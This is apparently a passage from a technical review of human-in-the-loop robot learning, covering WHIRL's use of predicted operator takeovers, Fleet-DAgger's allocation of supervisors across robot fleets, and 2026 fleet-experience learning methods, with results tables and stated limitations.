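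A takeover shows both how to recover from a problem and which situations the operator wants to avoid. WHIRL, from Yin and colleagues, uses the second kind of information to train an arm with a 16-DoF hand. The operator presses a pedal to take over, so every step has a record of who was in control. A network trained on these records predicts the probability $\hat{p}$ that the person will be in control at the next step.

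Part of the policy's training then favours actions with a high score on

$$J = \hat{r} - \hat{d} - 0.4\,\hat{p} - u$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward, $\hat{d}$ is the predicted probability that the episode ends, and $u$ measures how uncertain the model is about what happens next. Suppose two ways of grasping an object are otherwise equal, but the probability of a takeover is 60% for one and 10% for the other. The second grasp scores 0.2 higher. A few takeovers can therefore influence many later actions, including ones in states where nobody took over. The prediction doesn't enter the separate estimate of long-term reward, so the operator's habits don't change what counts as success.

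WHIRL also makes the search smaller. Like Res-HIL, it learns corrections to a frozen policy trained to copy demonstrations. It limits the hand corrections to three coordinated patterns, so the learner sets three numbers for the hand instead of 16. But the learner can't correct one finger independently unless a pattern allows it.

The table compares WHIRL with a version that learned from takeovers but had no predictive model. Nobody could correct the robot during these tests.

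| Task | Without the predictive model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 25 of 30 (83.3%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Picking up a LEGO piece | 23 of 30 (76.7%) | 29 of 30 (96.7%) |
| Picking up and placing an object | 18 of 30 (60%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Pulling a drawer open | 15 of 20 (75%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Opening a drawer, placing an object inside and closing it | 12 of 20 (60%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

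The differences are statistically significant for the first three tasks, while the two drawer tasks have p-values of about 0.08. Both versions had the same action space, so the results don't show how much the three hand patterns helped.

WHIRL also needed less human control during training. The largest relative drop was in pulling a drawer open, where the operator's share of the steps in the last five episodes fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. On the first three tasks, both versions eventually needed no human control, but WHIRL reached that point sooner. In a further test on two tasks, the policy needed the operator for longer when it didn't use the takeover predictions.

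This evidence comes from one operator and one training run for each task and method. The operator knew which method was running. To limit bias, Yin and colleagues had the operator take over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or had dropped or lost its grip on the object.

The predictions reflect that operator's habits. If a cautious operator often takes over in harmless situations, the robot will learn to avoid those too. If the operator tolerates risky behaviour, the robot won't learn from the predictions to avoid it. The network also needs examples before it is useful. In the drawer-pulling task, its predictions briefly increased human control before reducing it. People still had to record 15 to 30 demonstrations per task and calibrate the glove for each operator.

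### Sharing a few people among many robots

If robots can call for help, one person can look after several of them. Even if no two robots ever needed help at once, one person could handle at most six at an intervention rate of 14.6%, and only two at 34.3%. But if six robots each need help 14.6% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will need it at once about 21% of the time. A robot with a jammed plug can safely wait, but help may come too late for one that is dropping a tool.

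Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study how to assign $M$ people to $N$ robots that share one policy. They measure the return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N} \times \frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1 + \text{total time people spend helping}}\right]$$

Apart from the added 1, this is the average reward per robot divided by the average time each person spends helping. If 100 robots earn 50 points each and ten people each help for 200 steps, the return on human effort is about 0.25. If the robots earn as much with 100 steps of help per person, the return doubles to about 0.5.

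The measure leaves out the time people spend waiting for a call. It also rises if more people share the same total amount of helping, so comparisons are fair only between methods that use the same numbers of people and robots.

The method by Hoque and colleagues ranks the robots by priority and sends each free person to the highest-ranked one. Early in training, it leaves failed robots, such as those that have fallen over or dropped something, where they are and has people demonstrate the task on a few others. Later, it ranks failed robots first because only a person can reset them, followed by robots whose choice of action is uncertain and then robots that are likely to fail soon.

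In simulations with 100 robots, this method's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of four other ways of assigning help. The tasks included walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube with a four-fingered hand. Hoque and colleagues also ran a small test with four real robot arms and two people operating them remotely.

Assigning people to robots doesn't necessarily get harder with more action dimensions, because each robot needs only a priority score. Correcting a robot still gets harder, since the person has to operate all its joints. The scores can also be wrong, so a robot that is about to fail may not get help, even when someone is free, if neither its uncertainty nor its risk estimate is high.

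The people supervising a fleet of robots may correct them in different ways. *IIFL* (2023) allows each supervisor to have a different policy, whereas *Fleet-DAgger* assumes they all share one. Adding supervisors provides more help, but it can also add conflicting examples, which are a problem for a policy that averages them.

More recent robot fleets learn from their own attempts as well as from people. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), robots send everything they experience to a shared learner, but people still judge when a robot needs correcting. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses no new corrections after people have trained a first policy through demonstrations and interventions.

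One method takes up to three seconds from shortly before the end of a failed attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the shared policy more often on what the robots did in those moments. A robot that failed to close a box can therefore benefit from another that succeeded. On a phone-packaging task, a fleet of 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured in 120 trials on two robots that had not collected any of the training data.

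Nobody had to steer the robots during this stage, but operators labelled every attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scenes. This work grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, since each one adds more attempts. In the 96-robot run, a local fault also occurred every 22 minutes on average, although faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports how success changes with fleet size, but that doesn't show how much improvement each hour of human work produced.

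The labels must be correct because the policy copies whatever people mark as a success. The method also requires that at least one robot has succeeded from a similar position. If every robot fails in the same way, the search returns attempts that only look similar, and a person may have to demonstrate the missing movement.
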